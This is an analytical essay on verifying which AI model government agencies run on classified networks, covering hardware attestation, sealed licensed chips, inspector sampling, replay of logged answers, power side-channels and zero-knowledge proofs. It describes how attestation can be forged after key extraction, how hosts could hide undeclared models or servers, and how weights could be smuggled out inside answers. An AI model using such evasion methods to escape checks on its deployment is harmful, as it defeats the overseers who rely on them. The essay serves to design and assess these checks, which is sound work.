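In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use. He rated attested use of a model "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but would take roughly two or three years to put into products. He found that the obstacle was mainly commercial. Google and Amazon sold protected computing as infrastructure, but neither included it in its service for querying models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any such feature. He estimated that a signed certificate for every answer, like the one in the Cambridge prototype, was five to ten years away.

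Ansari also considered 12 combinations of who might cheat and how capable they were. Attestation was adequate in two of these, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one, and it did not apply in the other three. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable, state-level organization that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one scholar's judgment, although a second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five. But the finding about state-level organizations is hard to dispute, and it applies to American defense and intelligence agencies that run their own models.

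### An owner with unlimited physical access

Trusted execution environments protect a machine's contents from people who reach it through software. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the protections should stop an administrator from reading the weights in memory or copying them off a disk. They do not cover physical attack, a dishonest administrator of the attestation or key-release system, or a malicious software image supplied by the model's own vendor. The operator can also switch the machine off.

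In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an inexpensive physical attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). They extracted signing keys from fully patched machines (The Hacker News, 2025) and showed that they could use the keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a forged Intel attestation that a verifier accepted at the highest level of trust, even though its measurements were nonsense.

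Someone who has a chip's private key can forge its attestations. They can take the expected hashes from the approved list, add the verifier's nonce, and sign the result while the real server runs a different model. The verifier cannot distinguish the forgery from a genuine attestation. Revocation helps only if the chip's maker finds out which key leaked, and the machine's owner would be unlikely to report it.

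The forum post reports that Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and that AMD planned no firmware updates. Intel's memory encryption is part of the hardware, so a software patch can't fix it. Excluding physical attacks is defensible for the product they sell. A bank that rents a cloud server, for example, is mostly worried about hackers and nosy employees, and the cloud company has guards and cameras on site and a reputation to protect.

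On a classified network, the guards work for the party that outsiders want to check. Schneier notes that the TEE.fail attack requires control of the machine's operating system as well as physical access, which might stop an intruder but not the machine's owner. The agencies that run these networks also employ some of the world's best hardware specialists. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that memory encryption would defeat attackers with physical access, and they proposed Intel's and AMD's protections as alternatives to Amazon's. After TEE.fail, that assumption no longer holds for an Intel or AMD machine in the attacker's own building.

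Outsiders also have trouble judging what other weaknesses there might be. NVIDIA's GPU protections are proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct how they work in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Everyone also has to trust the maker's signature. If the maker, willingly or under orders, issued a genuine certificate for a key the government already held, the government would not need a physical attack.

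Attestation is still worth having on these networks. Without it, an administrator can delete a line from a prompt alone in a minute. If the prompt is measured and someone else controls the list of approved hashes, the administrator needs a specialist, physical access to the server and a way to keep the verifier's operators from investigating.

### Sealed chips and shared licenses

One proposed remedy is to make the hardware resistant to tampering by its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a smaller processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through the smaller processor, which can record it, encrypt it or sign statements about it. The design would be open source so that rival governments could examine it.

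If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. The mechanism could also blow tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip. A cheaper, *tamper-evident* enclosure would only show marks after someone had opened it, so inspectors would have to check the seals in person.

The smaller processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the AI chip unless it receives a software update regularly, for example every three months. It could also require an unexpired license for certain kinds of work. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a quorum, a minimum number of parties who must agree. The proposal is mainly about treaties between states, but the same mechanism could divide control within one government.

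Licensing would still work across an air gap, because a license is a small signed file that a technician can carry in on a disk. The license would list the chips it covers, the approved hashes and an expiry date. The enclosure would need its own clock, or the owner could keep an old license valid by setting the date back.

Suppose the license has five signers: the department, its inspector general, the vendor, a congressional committee and a court-appointed expert. Any three can renew it. The president can replace the secretary and remove the inspector general, and the government has shown that it can put enormous pressure on a vendor, so the executive might be able to collect three signatures without asking Congress or the court. If renewal takes four signatures, the executive needs at least one from the committee or the expert, but any two signers can then stop the system by refusing or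 failing to turn up.

If renewal takes k signatures out of n, then k dishonest signers can approve anything, and n − k + 1 absent or stubborn ones can block everything. For a fixed n, raising k to make abuse harder necessarily makes a shutdown easier. Giving a congressional committee the power to shut off military equipment might also be unconstitutional.

No such chip is available for frontier models. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones may have to compromise on security. It is much easier to build an enclosure that keeps out a thief than one that keeps out a government with a laboratory and spare chips to practice on.

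### Would the military accept it?

An officer has good reason to object to this idea, because if a license expires while a headquarters is under attack and cut off from the signers, the software stops working. Even NVIDIA's simpler design has this drawback. The tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* require the model to stay locked if the attestation data has expired, the key service is down or the vendor has disabled the key. These checks happen at startup, so a model that was already running would probably continue, but a power cut would force it to restart and go through the checks again. The vendor's ability to disable the key is close to what Emil Michael accused Anthropic of having. It also appears to conflict with Trump's June memo, which requires that no company be able to disable a national security system.

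Longer licenses would help. If each one lasts 90 days and the signers renew it every 30, a site always has at least 60 days left on its license. The rule could also cover only the systems where abuse of citizens is most likely, such as those that analyze intercepted messages, and leave out weapons and field headquarters.

It is probably better to separate recording a lapsed license from disabling the chip. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional. When a license lapsed, the chip could keep working but add a mark to every later attestation, which nobody could erase, showing that it was unlicensed. A commander could then keep using the chip in an emergency but would have to explain the unlicensed use afterward. A president who ignored the signers could also keep using it without immediate consequences, so this approach works only if somebody reads the attestations and has the power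 to act on them.

Licensed chips would also give enemies something new to attack. A foreign intelligence service that stole enough signing keys could approve an altered model, and one that disabled enough signers could stop renewals. A faulty update might block every chip at once. The sensors could also give false alarms. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, an agency with 10,000 chips would lose the use of ten, which is tolerable in a data center but not on a submarine with one server. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the programmable processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This addresses the most frightening case, in which an enemy destroys all the chips with one command.

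The hardest objection to answer is that the executive can buy other hardware. An attestation can show that a particular chip has loaded a particular model, but it can't rule out another server in the next room. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for drones and other military systems, where they say it is very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps out the chip when a conflict starts.

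Encryption narrows the loophole somewhat. If the vendor encrypts a model so that only certain sealed chips can read it, the agency can't move that model to an ordinary server and would have to find another one to run there. But the Pentagon has shown with Anthropic that it can replace a model within months, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on unsealed chips. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but they are good enough to read messages and compile lists.

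Replacing a large system would at least take time and leave traces. Somebody would have to buy and install the servers and find the electricity to run them, and the staff would see that the licensed machines were idle. But a small system of a few dozen GPUs fits in a couple of racks, and a secret program could probably buy them without anyone outside it noticing, so sealed chips would need to come with a reliable count of the machines in the building.

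## On-site checks by cleared inspectors

A cleared inspector can walk into the data center and count the servers herself. She can also choose which ones to examine, connect her own equipment to them and read what people asked the model. Public sources do not appear to show whether anyone inspects AI models on American classified networks this way. Most of the methods come from researchers who want rival countries to be able to check each other's data centers. Some are easier to use when the inspector and the host belong to the same government, but others are much harder.

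### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose an agency runs a model on 200 servers. The inspectors already have the hash of the reference version, the approved instructions, and a trusted copy of the model. The copy is on their own machine, which stays in a locked room at the site so that the weights never leave.

The inspectors first ask the agency for a list of every machine that can run the model, with its serial number and location, then walk through the building to compare the list with the racks. The agency has to sign the list before it learns which machines the inspectors will examine. Otherwise it could remove a machine it didn't want examined.

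The inspectors then choose some servers at random, perhaps by rolling dice in front of their hosts, and go straight to them. An administrator can swap a model in minutes, so an agency that knew the choice a day ahead could install the approved model only on those servers.

At each server, the inspectors check that the seals on the case are unbroken and carry the numbers recorded on their last visit. Then they hash the weights. The server could report a false hash, so it is safer to shut it down, remove the drive and connect the drive to a reader that the inspectors trust. If the hash matches the approved model's, the right weights were on the drive, but the server might normally load different weights over the network. To check for that, the inspectors can restart the server, ask it questions they chose themselves and later compare its answers with those from the trusted copy of the model.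 They also compare the instructions, filters and routing settings with the approved ones.

In the last step, the inspectors draw old records from the logs. Each record needs to contain the complete input (including the system prompt), the answer and the settings. The inspectors run the input through their trusted copy to see whether it gives the same answer, a method known as *re-execution* or replay. For this to work, the agency has to lock in the contents of the logs before the inspection. If it gives the inspectors a hash of each day's log that night, an administrator can't rewrite a record months later without causing a mismatch.

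Unlike hashing, replay covers the time between visits. If an agency ran another model all spring and restored the approved one before the inspectors arrived, its drives would pass every check, but its records from the spring would not replay correctly.

### How many servers to check

Suppose that k of the agency's N servers run another model and the inspectors check n of them at random. The probability that they find at least one of the k is

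1 − C(N−k, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain only good servers.

If 10 of a site's 200 servers run another model, inspectors who check 20 servers at random have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. Checking 50 raises the chance to about 95%. Three separate visits, with 20 servers checked at random each time, raise it to 96% if the same 10 servers stay in place.

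Sampling is much less effective against a small abuse. If only one of 200 servers runs another model, checking 20 finds it 10% of the time, and the inspectors would need to check 190 to reach 95%. A single server with eight GPUs can run a good open-weight model for a small office, which is enough for an official who wants to compile files on journalists. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch an agency that has replaced its model on all its servers, but it will probably miss a secret program that uses only one.

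At this scale, the inspectors might do better to check every server. If each takes half an hour, five inspectors working separately could check all 200 in two and a half days. The agency would probably object to the downtime, but it could take a few servers offline at a time.

### Replaying old answers

The same formula applies to sampling the logs as to the evaluators' behavioral tests. If a fraction f of the answers came from another model and the inspectors replay m records chosen at random, they catch at least one of those answers with probability 1 − (1−f)^m. If f is 1%, 300 replays catch at least one about 95% of the time, whether the log holds a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

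Rare abuse is again harder to find. If 500 of an agency's million daily answers came from another model, inspectors who replayed 300 answers would have only about a 14% chance of catching one. They would need to replay about 6,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

The formula assumes that every replay gives a clear verdict, but the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU does an enormous number of additions for each token, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change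 which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model set to always choose the likeliest token gave 80 different answers to one input in 1,000 runs.

Token choice is also partly random by design. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A *seed*, a starting number that the agency can log, determines all the random amounts. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same seed for the original run and the replay, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

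When a recorded token doesn't match the one the trusted copy prefers, the inspectors measure how far its total falls below the preferred token's total. Rounding usually produces small gaps, and a different model produces larger and more frequent ones. To set a tolerance, the inspectors run the approved model many times on approved hardware, average the gaps over batches of tokens and choose a limit that these batches rarely exceed, say 1% of the time.

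Replay worked well in tests on three open-weight models. About 300 tokens of output, or roughly half a page, were enough to detect that a model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes took a few thousand tokens. The tests mostly covered rounding and errors in how the software picks tokens, so the results don't show how easily a replay would detect a model retrained to refuse less.

The tolerance must also cover every kind of hardware and software that the inspectors accept. For the largest of the three models, the smallest changes became hard to detect with the standard score once the researchers allowed two types of GPU. One legitimate piece of software differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of the main results. An agency with something to hide would therefore have a reason to declare as many configurations as possible, so the inspectors should insist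 on one or two.

A tolerance also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest records, 300 replays will produce about three false alarms. If 1% of the records came from another model, the same replays will also produce about three real alarms, so the inspectors would have to replay more records from the same servers and dates to see whether the mismatches cluster. A loose tolerance can also help a thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and smuggles the model's weights out by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. A tighter tolerance leaves less room to hide them.

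More recent work suggests that inspectors may not need a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a replay can match the original bit for bit if the log records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the server was processing together at each step. Only the last, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. Different physical copies of the same GPU gave identical results. The exceptions were a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which an agency could avoid.

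Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, so an inspector wouldn't need to trust a GPU. He tested it on a model with 4 billion weights, which is very small. He estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors. Including the computation needed to imitate the GPU raises his estimate to at least 30, which an agency could easily afford.

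Even a perfect replay can't show whether the request was proper. Someone has to read the request to judge that, which is a strong reason to let inspectors read the logs as well as test them.

### Machines and logs that nobody declared

Both calculations are valid only if the agency's server list and logs are complete. If the ten servers with another model are in a locked room that isn't on the list, the inspectors could check all 200 declared servers and replay every record without finding them. A declared server could also answer some requests without logging them.

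One remedy for missing logs is a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data and show which declared request it belongs to. The host could not do this for an answer it had never logged. The device also rewrites the timing and labels of the data so nobody can hide a message in them. The researchers expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

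On a classified network, the model's answers may never leave the building, so the taps would have to go between the servers and the analysts' terminals. They would miss any answers that an analyst carried out of the server room on a disk.

A chip's electricity use can reveal computation that sends no data over a tapped cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA GPU. From five-second recordings, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether the GPU was training a model, running one or doing something else. The operator could use software to fake the chip's own report of its power use, but not the probe's reading. However, inspectors need physical access to install the probe and would probably have to monitor it continuously.

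Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach with the same type of GPU. He recorded the current during declared work and had a program flag any current that looked different. Over a day of testing, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. This method could help inspectors catch an agency that secretly retrains its model on the inspected servers.

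The first recording is the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of normal work used to set the alarm, the program completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem, so inspectors would have to watch the machine closely while they made the recording. Kimpson also didn't test whether the program could detect a second model answering questions alongside the approved one. That abuse is probably more likely than hidden training on a classified network, and it might look very similar to legitimate use.

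A power meter for the whole building also tests for training, and is simpler but less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day.

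Inspectors can also do *compute accounting*, which compares the work the machines did with the work the agency declared. Suppose the servers can produce 100 million tokens a day, the power readings show they were busy around the clock, and the logs for one day contain only 60 million tokens. The agency has to explain what the servers were doing for the other 40% of the time. The comparison would expose a large hidden workload but not 500 improper requests among a million, because nobody can estimate a server's output that precisely.

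None of these checks work for servers in another building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues place undeclared machines outside the scope of their design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains why electricity bills are little help in finding them. Even a 10-megawatt data center can blend in with other large users of power. At around 0.1 megawatts, there are tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, as well as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets with a similar load. A few dozen GPUs use even less, perhaps 0.05 megawatts.

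The inspectors would have to fall back on older methods. They could compare purchase records with the machines they found, check the building plans for hidden rooms as nuclear inspectors do, and interview the staff.

### Two designs for rival states

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, combined many of these methods in a study of how countries could check compliance with an agreement on AI. The study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

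| Layer | What it would do | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Severe unsolved security problems; countries might have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors replay declared work and look for work left unexplained | Unsolved technical problems; countries would have to build sensors and trusted computers |
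| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already exists, but effectiveness unclear |

They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The power experiments of 2026 are a start on the third layer, but the two that used real hardware involved a single GPU.

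The RAND study is about thousands of chips running for months, and it allows for the possibility that a small share of their use goes unnoticed. This is reasonable for a treaty meant to stop a country from secretly training a frontier model, but less reasonable for checking whether a government is misusing AI against its own people. One percent of a 10,000-GPU cluster is 100 GPUs, which is negligible for such training but enough to run AI models that read a great many people's messages.

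Cankaya, who also worked on exact replay, gives a more specific design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. As described above, the taps hash all traffic and the verifier later challenges random hashes. The host then brings the matching data into an isolated room in its own data center. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster replays the work and checks it against the agreed rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

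If the host can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check immediately. If the replay gives a different result, or the clusters disagree, the two sides investigate. Cankaya points out that inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray. The system won't deter cheaters who can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating.

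The design also includes a test for hidden models. The verifier fills all of a server's spare memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it under a tight time limit. A server that kept a second model in memory would have to store some of the random data elsewhere and would respond too slowly. Filling the working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling the drives takes hours. Experiments with this test are at an early stage.

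Cankaya wants the system to be ready within weeks or months of a decision to use it, use existing parts and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built the whole system. He calls the paper a working draft, says its analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped and asks experts to point out mistakes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. It rated coarse power monitoring as usable now. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

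Much of the MIRI design exists to stop a foreign inspector from stealing weights and secrets. An inspection inside one government could skip many of the design's least mature parts, because the agency can show the logs to an inspector with the right clearance and let her replay them on an ordinary server.

### Lessons from warhead inspections

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the warhead is built. The researchers developed the *information barrier*, which takes the measurement, analyzes it out of the inspector's sight and shows only a yes or no.

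American laboratories built several of these systems, and Cankaya describes two. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine fully. TRIS used custom hardware to analyze a compressed version of the radiation spectrum. Such systems can compare the object with a *template*, a recording from a genuine warhead, but the inspector needs a way to confirm that the template is genuine. Kimpson compares this to the problem of getting an authentic recording of a GPU's normal work. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the reference version of a model is genuine.

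In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a warhead test that never produces the secret measurement. They called it a *zero-knowledge* test because the inspector learns nothing except whether the object matches. The host sends neutrons through a genuine warhead and through the object in question, with an array of detectors behind each. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to, say, 1,000. A detector that should register 300 neutrons starts at 700. A genuine warhead then produces 1,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about its design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to that same detector would produce 1,150.

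The host could try to hide the fake by preloading 550 instead. But the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind which object, so the trick has a 50% chance of failing each time. After ten rounds, the host's chance of avoiding detection is about one in a thousand.

Model weights are easier to check than warheads because a hash comparison already gives a yes-or-no result. A device that hashes a drive and lights a green or red lamp is a kind of information barrier. It would be useful when the agency allows inspectors into the building but doesn't trust them with the weights.

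The agency will worry that the device used to read the model's weights also secretly copies them. The inspectors will worry that someone has tampered with the device so that it always signals a pass. One common answer is to build several identical devices, choose one at random to use, and take another apart to inspect it. The device that read the weights can then stay at the site.

Cankaya doubts that two rivals could ever both trust a complicated chip. He writes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a chip maker could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore trusts only its own computers. Both sides' computers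 receive the same data through a glass splitter, which is simple enough to examine under a microscope, and their results must match.

Hashing a drive can work the same way, with the agency and the inspectors each using their own reader. If the results differ, both sides know immediately that at least one reader is faulty or rigged.

### When both sides belong to one government

A domestic inspector has some advantages over a foreign one. She and the host are subject to the same laws, and she may be able to see secrets that no country would show a foreigner. The agency's leaders may also want her to succeed, at least if an intruder or a rogue administrator is responsible for any wrongdoing.

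Her position is much weaker if the head of the agency, or the president, is responsible for the abuse. A foreign government cannot dismiss its rival's inspectors. It also cannot stop the rival from spying on it, which is why national intelligence is one of RAND's six layers. A domestic inspection lacks this layer because the intelligence agencies belong to the executive, which may also supply the inspectors' equipment.

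The penalty for cheating also differs between a treaty and a single government. Cankaya assumes a "covert" adversary, one that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary is deterred if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what it would gain. Under a treaty, the penalty may be that the other country resumes its own weapons program. Within one government, the officials who receive the inspectors' report may be the ones who ordered the abuse. They can classify the report, and if they then face no penalty, even a 95% chance of getting caught won't deter them.

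A domestic version of the MIRI design could give one of the three clusters to somebody outside the executive branch. That person could refuse to approve a false verdict, but would still need the executive's permission to enter the room.

### Who the inspectors could be

The vendor's engineers could do most of the inspection work now, but they shouldn't do it alone, because the vendor is poorly placed to check itself or its customer.

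The national laboratories are probably the best source of inspectors. Sandia developed TRIS and Brookhaven developed CIVET, so the laboratories have experience building equipment that two parties who distrust each other must both accept. Many of their scientists already hold clearances. Contractors run the laboratories for the Department of Energy, which makes them somewhat independent of the Pentagon but not of the president. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia also use a frontier model from OpenAI on a classified network, which gives them practical experience but also some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

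The security agencies, above all the NSA, have the strongest technical skills and might find a doctored chip or a hidden connection that anyone else would miss. But the NSA is also a customer, and its director is responsible for the security of these systems, so NSA inspectors who found a serious failure might be reporting on their own director.

Congress could send committee staff or auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. They are the only candidates who don't work for the executive branch or depend on its contracts. They would probably have to borrow engineers, and the laboratories are an obvious source. Cankaya suggests that inspectors of diverse backgrounds can keep watch on each other, which would be another advantage of a mixed team.

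All of these candidates need the executive branch's cooperation to get in. Executive agencies investigate applicants for clearances, including congressional staff. For most of the candidates, they also grant the clearances and can revoke them, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess those decisions. The agency under inspection can also stop an inspector without changing her clearance. If she finds a rack that isn't on the list, her escort might say it belongs to a program she has no need to know about. He may be telling the truth, but she can't check without permission from the people who run the program.

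Several rules would make it harder for an agency to abuse its control over inspectors' access. Before an inspection starts, the inspectors could get access to every program that uses the model for a fixed term of several years. An agency that removed an inspector early would have to send its reasons in writing to a congressional committee cleared to read them, though it could still invent those reasons.

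The strongest rule would treat a refused inspection as a failed one. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a country won't cooperate. An AI model's authorization to operate could lapse unless inspectors had signed off within the last 90 days, so an agency that kept them out would lose the use of its model. Congress would have to put this rule in a statute, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in one.

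## Evidence that can leave the classified network

Whatever an inspector learns at a classified site is probably classified too, so voters, courts and legislators without access to classified information may never hear of it. Cryptography lets an agency release some evidence without revealing the secrets behind it. The simplest method is for the agency to publish a number that reveals nothing at the time and that the agency can't change later.

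### Sealing a record today and opening it later

A *cryptographic commitment* is the digital version of a sealed envelope left with a witness. An agency could make one every night:

1. Its staff write a record, m, that gives the date, the name of the system and the hashes of its weights, instructions and filters.
2. They generate a secret random number, r, about 77 digits long.
3. They join r and m and compute the hash, c = H(r ‖ m). They publish c where they can't edit it later, for example in several newspapers.
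4. When the record is no longer sensitive, they release m and r. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The random number r keeps outsiders from guessing which model the agency uses. If the agency sealed only the hash of the weights, a foreign intelligence service could download the few thousand most popular open-weight models, hash each one and look for a match. It could test for a closed model the same way only if it had a stolen copy. With r included, the service would also have to guess a 77-digit number.

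Officials could reveal the record behind a published hash to one person instead of to everyone. If a newspaper reported in 2028 that an agency had run an altered model on a particular day in 2027, a judge could order the agency to hand over that day's record in private and check it against the published hash. The agency couldn't substitute a different record after the fact, because nobody knows how to find a second record that produces the same hash.

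The same method works for documents. The Intercept could not establish whether P00003, the contract document that asked for "minimal refusal rates", was a draft. If the Pentagon had published a sealed value for the contract on the day of signing, reporters could have checked the file they received against it. The Pentagon could still have kept parts secret by sealing each paragraph separately and opening only some of them. Each paragraph would need its own random number, because otherwise a reader who could see all but one short phrase might guess the phrase and confirm the guess with a hash.

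A commitment proves very little by itself. It prevents the agency from changing a record later, but the record may have been false when it was written. It may also have been true of one server while a different model did the sensitive work on another. An agency that published a hundred values a night could seal a different record in each and later open whichever looked best, so each system needs its own label and should be limited to one value per night. Staff might also claim to have lost r, without which the value can't be opened, so they should deposit a copy of r and the record the same day with a court or committee that can store secrets.

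### Hashes of open-weight models

A cleared auditor can check an open-weight model without the vendor's help. She takes a printed list of the public files' hashes into the data center and compares them with the hashes of the deployed files. The only result that leaves the building is whether they match.

Naming the model would let outsiders test it, but it would also give enemies an exact copy to practice attacks on. As a compromise, the auditor could report only that the model's hash appears on a list of, say, 50 models that independent researchers have examined.

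If a host converted a published model, its fingerprint would no longer match the original's, as happens with closed models, but outsiders could repeat the conversion. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program that converts a published model to whole-number arithmetic and always produces the same result, so anyone with the public files can recompute the converted model's fingerprint.

It is unclear which open-weight models, if any, run on American classified networks. Officials did not specify which models would run there first when they announced the May agreements, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). TechSpot interpreted the inclusion of NVIDIA and Reflection as a push toward open source, but Reflection had not released a model by July. The military and its contractors have shown interest in building secure offline systems on OpenAI's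 open-weight models, according to *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude, but both are closed models, so there is no public copy to compare them with.

### Proving where an answer came from

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input, and reveals nothing else. It applies the principle of the zero-knowledge warhead test to a calculation. The person checking the proof doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip.

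These proofs rely on random checks that are very hard to fool. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that A times B equals C, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about three million multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided the random numbers come from a large enough range.

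A proof system applies similar checks to every step of the model's computation. The agency's computer first commits to all the intermediate numbers, then hashes the commitments to derive the random choices used in the checks, so it can't adjust the numbers once it knows the choices. The checker doesn't need to communicate with the computer, so a technician could carry the finished proof across an air gap on a disk. In the zero-knowledge versions, random masks hide the actual numbers.

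Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion weights. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. In the same month, November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a much larger model. The table gives Solberg's measurements for Sable and the FlashProve measurements reported in Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

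| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
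| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. That rules out Sable for a closed model that an agency uses every day.

At FlashProve's speed, an agency that handled a million 1,024-token requests a day would need about 108 GPUs running around the clock to prove them all. If the agency instead sealed its log each night and a public lottery then picked 300 records to prove, one GPU could prove them in about 47 minutes. Those proofs would be as likely to reveal that a different model had been used as replaying the same number of records, and no inspector would have to enter the building.

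That estimate is generous to FlashProve. Solberg points out that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random part of token choice, and it would accept a reply that somebody had cut short. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which seems a fair description.

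### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve and Sable first convert the model to whole numbers to avoid the variable rounding of ordinary GPU arithmetic. Their proofs therefore apply to the converted model, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same token as most likely at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. An agency would have to give analysts the converted model; otherwise its published proofs would be about a model that nobody used. Using the converted model might be tolerable, since two newer models lost no more than 1.6 points on a broad multiple-choice exam after conversion.

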